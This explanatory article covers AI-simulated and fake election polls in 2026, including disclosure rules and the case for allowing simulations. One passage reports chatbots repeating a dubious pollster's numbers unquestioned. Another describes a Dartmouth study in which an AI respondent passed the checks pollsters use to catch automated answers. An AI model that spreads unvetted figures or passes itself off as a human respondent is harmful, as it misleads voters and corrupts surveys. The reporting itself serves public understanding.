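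By then chatbots were repeating the numbers. In *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers*, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) reports that it had been asking seven AI services common voter questions about 63 competitive races since July. Of the 151,872 answers it had collected, 869 (about 0.6%) quoted a Wedgewood poll, but these covered 15 of the races and appeared on 83 of the 85 days of testing. Microsoft's Copilot gave 298 of the 869, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147 and Google's Gemini 13. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none of those the nonprofit reviewed questioned the pollster.

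Most of the 869 answers cited websites that list polls, which is probably how the numbers reached the chatbots, but the citations don't prove it. RealClearPolling appeared in 261 of the answers, yet its parent company told the Washington Post that the site had never listed Wedgewood. Wedgewood's own website had no staff directory and looked like a placeholder.

It is not known how Wedgewood made up its numbers or whether it used a language model. A simulated electorate would have made fabrication easier, since it can produce thousands of individual answers with believable differences between groups. Strength In Numbers (2026), Morris's newsletter, warns that AI tools have made it trivial to fabricate results and the accompanying paperwork. FiftyPlusOne's first clue was a sample that resembled the population too closely. One would expect such a sample from personas drawn from a census table,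 but a careful forger could add realistic flaws.

A third case involved real interviews. FiftyPlusOne found that James Fishback, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, had paid the Public Sentiment Institute $1,575 on June 9. The next day, the firm released a poll of his primary without naming a sponsor. In August it said that no candidate had paid for its latest poll. It later admitted that it had reassigned some supporters of a rival, Jay Collins, to Fishback because it did not believe Collins could have support in the twenties. Collins finished in the mid-twenties and Fishback got 10%. The firm called this its own error of judgement. The original answers were about right, but the analysts replaced some of them with what they expected voters to say.

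### What could happen next

Campaigns have long released their favourable polls and kept the others private. Simulations could make this easier, because a campaign can run twenty in an afternoon. If the simulations' errors on the candidate's margin are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of four points, the most favourable of the twenty will overstate that margin by about 7.5 points on average. The campaign could publish that one without altering any answers. Novelli and colleagues foresee the same behaviour inside parties, where rival factions might commission simulations until one supports their side. There is no documented case of either so far.

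A false forecast could also earn money on a prediction market. A trader could buy a candidate's contracts at 40 cents, publish a simulation showing the candidate ahead, and sell if the price reached 45. The trader would profit even if no voter heard of the forecast. Markets on obscure races would be the easiest targets, because many of them attract little money. This, too, is conjecture so far. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket looked for trades by the creator of the Median Strategies polls and found none. The exchanges have an interest in finding none, but they have also caught traders this year for other abuses, such as using inside information.

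Someone could also slip simulated people into a real survey. Digital Watch's *Poll manipulation by AI threatens democratic accuracy, according to a new study* describes research at Dartmouth College in which an AI respondent passed nearly all the tests that pollsters use to catch careless or automated answers. A few dozen such respondents would have changed the predicted winner in several major polls before the 2024 election. In a poll of 1,500 people, for example, a one-point lead is 15 people, so 16 false answers for the other side would reverse it. The study shows that such manipulation is possible but doesn't show that anyone has done it. If the practice became common, researchers would lose the surveys of real people that they use to check simulations.

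The same danger exists in reverse. A simulation whose personas search the news could have found Wedgewood's polls, as the chatbots evidently did, and its forecast might then have appeared to confirm them.

### The simulated poll in Axios

A March 2026 Axios report shows how simulated opinion can become news without any intention to deceive. Heartland Forward, an American nonprofit, had hired Aaru to study attitudes to deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. The nonprofit's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) states that 88% of Americans consider such deaths a serious problem and that 67.7% of "rural respondents" have experienced complications themselves or are close to someone who has. A note at the end explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals and claims that the method avoids bias, but it does not describe the model or how anyone checked the results.

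Axios later added a note about Aaru, but only under the original story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), which Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht criticised in a New York Times essay, *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*. Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), a local story about Arkansas, repeated the 88% figure without mentioning a simulation. It also reported that awareness was lowest in the communities most affected, the kind of claim about particular groups that simulations get wrong most often.

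In July the same campaign commissioned a survey of 1,001 registered voters, and Axios' *Poll* (2026) gave its dates, sample size and margin of error. Its questions were different from Aaru's, so it can't show whether Aaru's figures were right.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas she fears that if political leaders learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public, people may come to accept an artificial picture of their own opinions. That is a prediction, but the Arkansas story is a small example of how it could begin.

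### Disclosure rules and the law

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, changed its rules in June. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) now defines respondents as human beings and reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from them. Researchers may still generate answers with AI, but they must label those answers, explain how they produced them and describe any human checks. They must also name the sponsor, report the number of human responses and acknowledge the limits of the AI tools. The title of Heartland Forward's document, which appeared before the change, would break the new rules.

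The Insights Association, which represents market researchers, has also revisited its rules. Melanie Courtright, a member of its standards committee, writes in *Code in Action* that the aim is to make the use of synthetic data deliberate and transparent, without blocking innovation or endorsing it uncritically.

These codes are not laws. Bode and Groome report that no federal law governs the use of AI in American elections, and that Lia Merivaki, who studies election administration, has urged state and local governments to write their own rules. Existing polling laws may not cover simulations. Italy, for example, bans the publication of voting-intention polls in the last 15 days before a vote. If a simulation is not a poll, as AAPOR insists, its seller could argue that a ban like this does not apply.

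Polling aggregators have acted faster. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) excludes all simulations, including those that mix real and artificial respondents. The site argues on statistical grounds that simulations tend to have the same errors as one another, and sometimes the same errors as the polls. It also worries about a feedback loop in which simulations are trained on polls that already contain simulated answers. Morris, one of the site's writers, also works with Verasight, which sells interviews with real people.

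Adding AI agents to a poll's sample can shift the result and make it look more precise than it is. In March, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents. If support for a candidate were 50% among the people and 60% among the agents, the published figure would be 52.3%. The margin of error, calculated with the usual formula, would also fall from 5.1 points to 4.4, although the firm had interviewed no more people. Even Ben Warner of Electric Twin, who sells simulations, did not think the approach was particularly defensible.

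A policy like this keeps out companies that are open about what they do, but it would not have stopped Wedgewood, which claimed to have interviewed people. FiftyPlusOne therefore plans to meet new pollsters in person or by video and to inspect more raw data. Clement calculates that pollsters whose websites named no staff, including Wedgewood, produced 14% of the New York Times' polls of the national congressional vote and competitive Senate races. After he raised the issue, one firm published the names of its team and another took down its website.

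### The case for allowing simulations

AAPOR chose to regulate AI-generated answers rather than ban them. Its task force's report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), recommends a disclosure framework meant to support innovation and protect data quality. There are good reasons not to ban simulations. Novelli and colleagues concede that a small party that cannot afford focus groups may be better off with a simulation than with its leader's intuition. Warner sees polls and simulations as tools for different jobs, and thinks his own system would already be useful for modelling turnout.

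In their essay for Harvard's Ash Center, Schneier and colleagues add that a campaign can ask simulated voters about issues nobody has discussed yet and follow up immediately on puzzling answers. That seems a sensible way to prepare a questionnaire for real people. They also suggest simulating groups too small to poll reliably, which is riskier because often nobody can tell whether the model is right about those groups.

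Banning public forecasts would also do harm, because outsiders need them to judge a seller's record. A seller worried about influencing voters can publish a hash of its forecast before election day and the forecast itself after voting ends.
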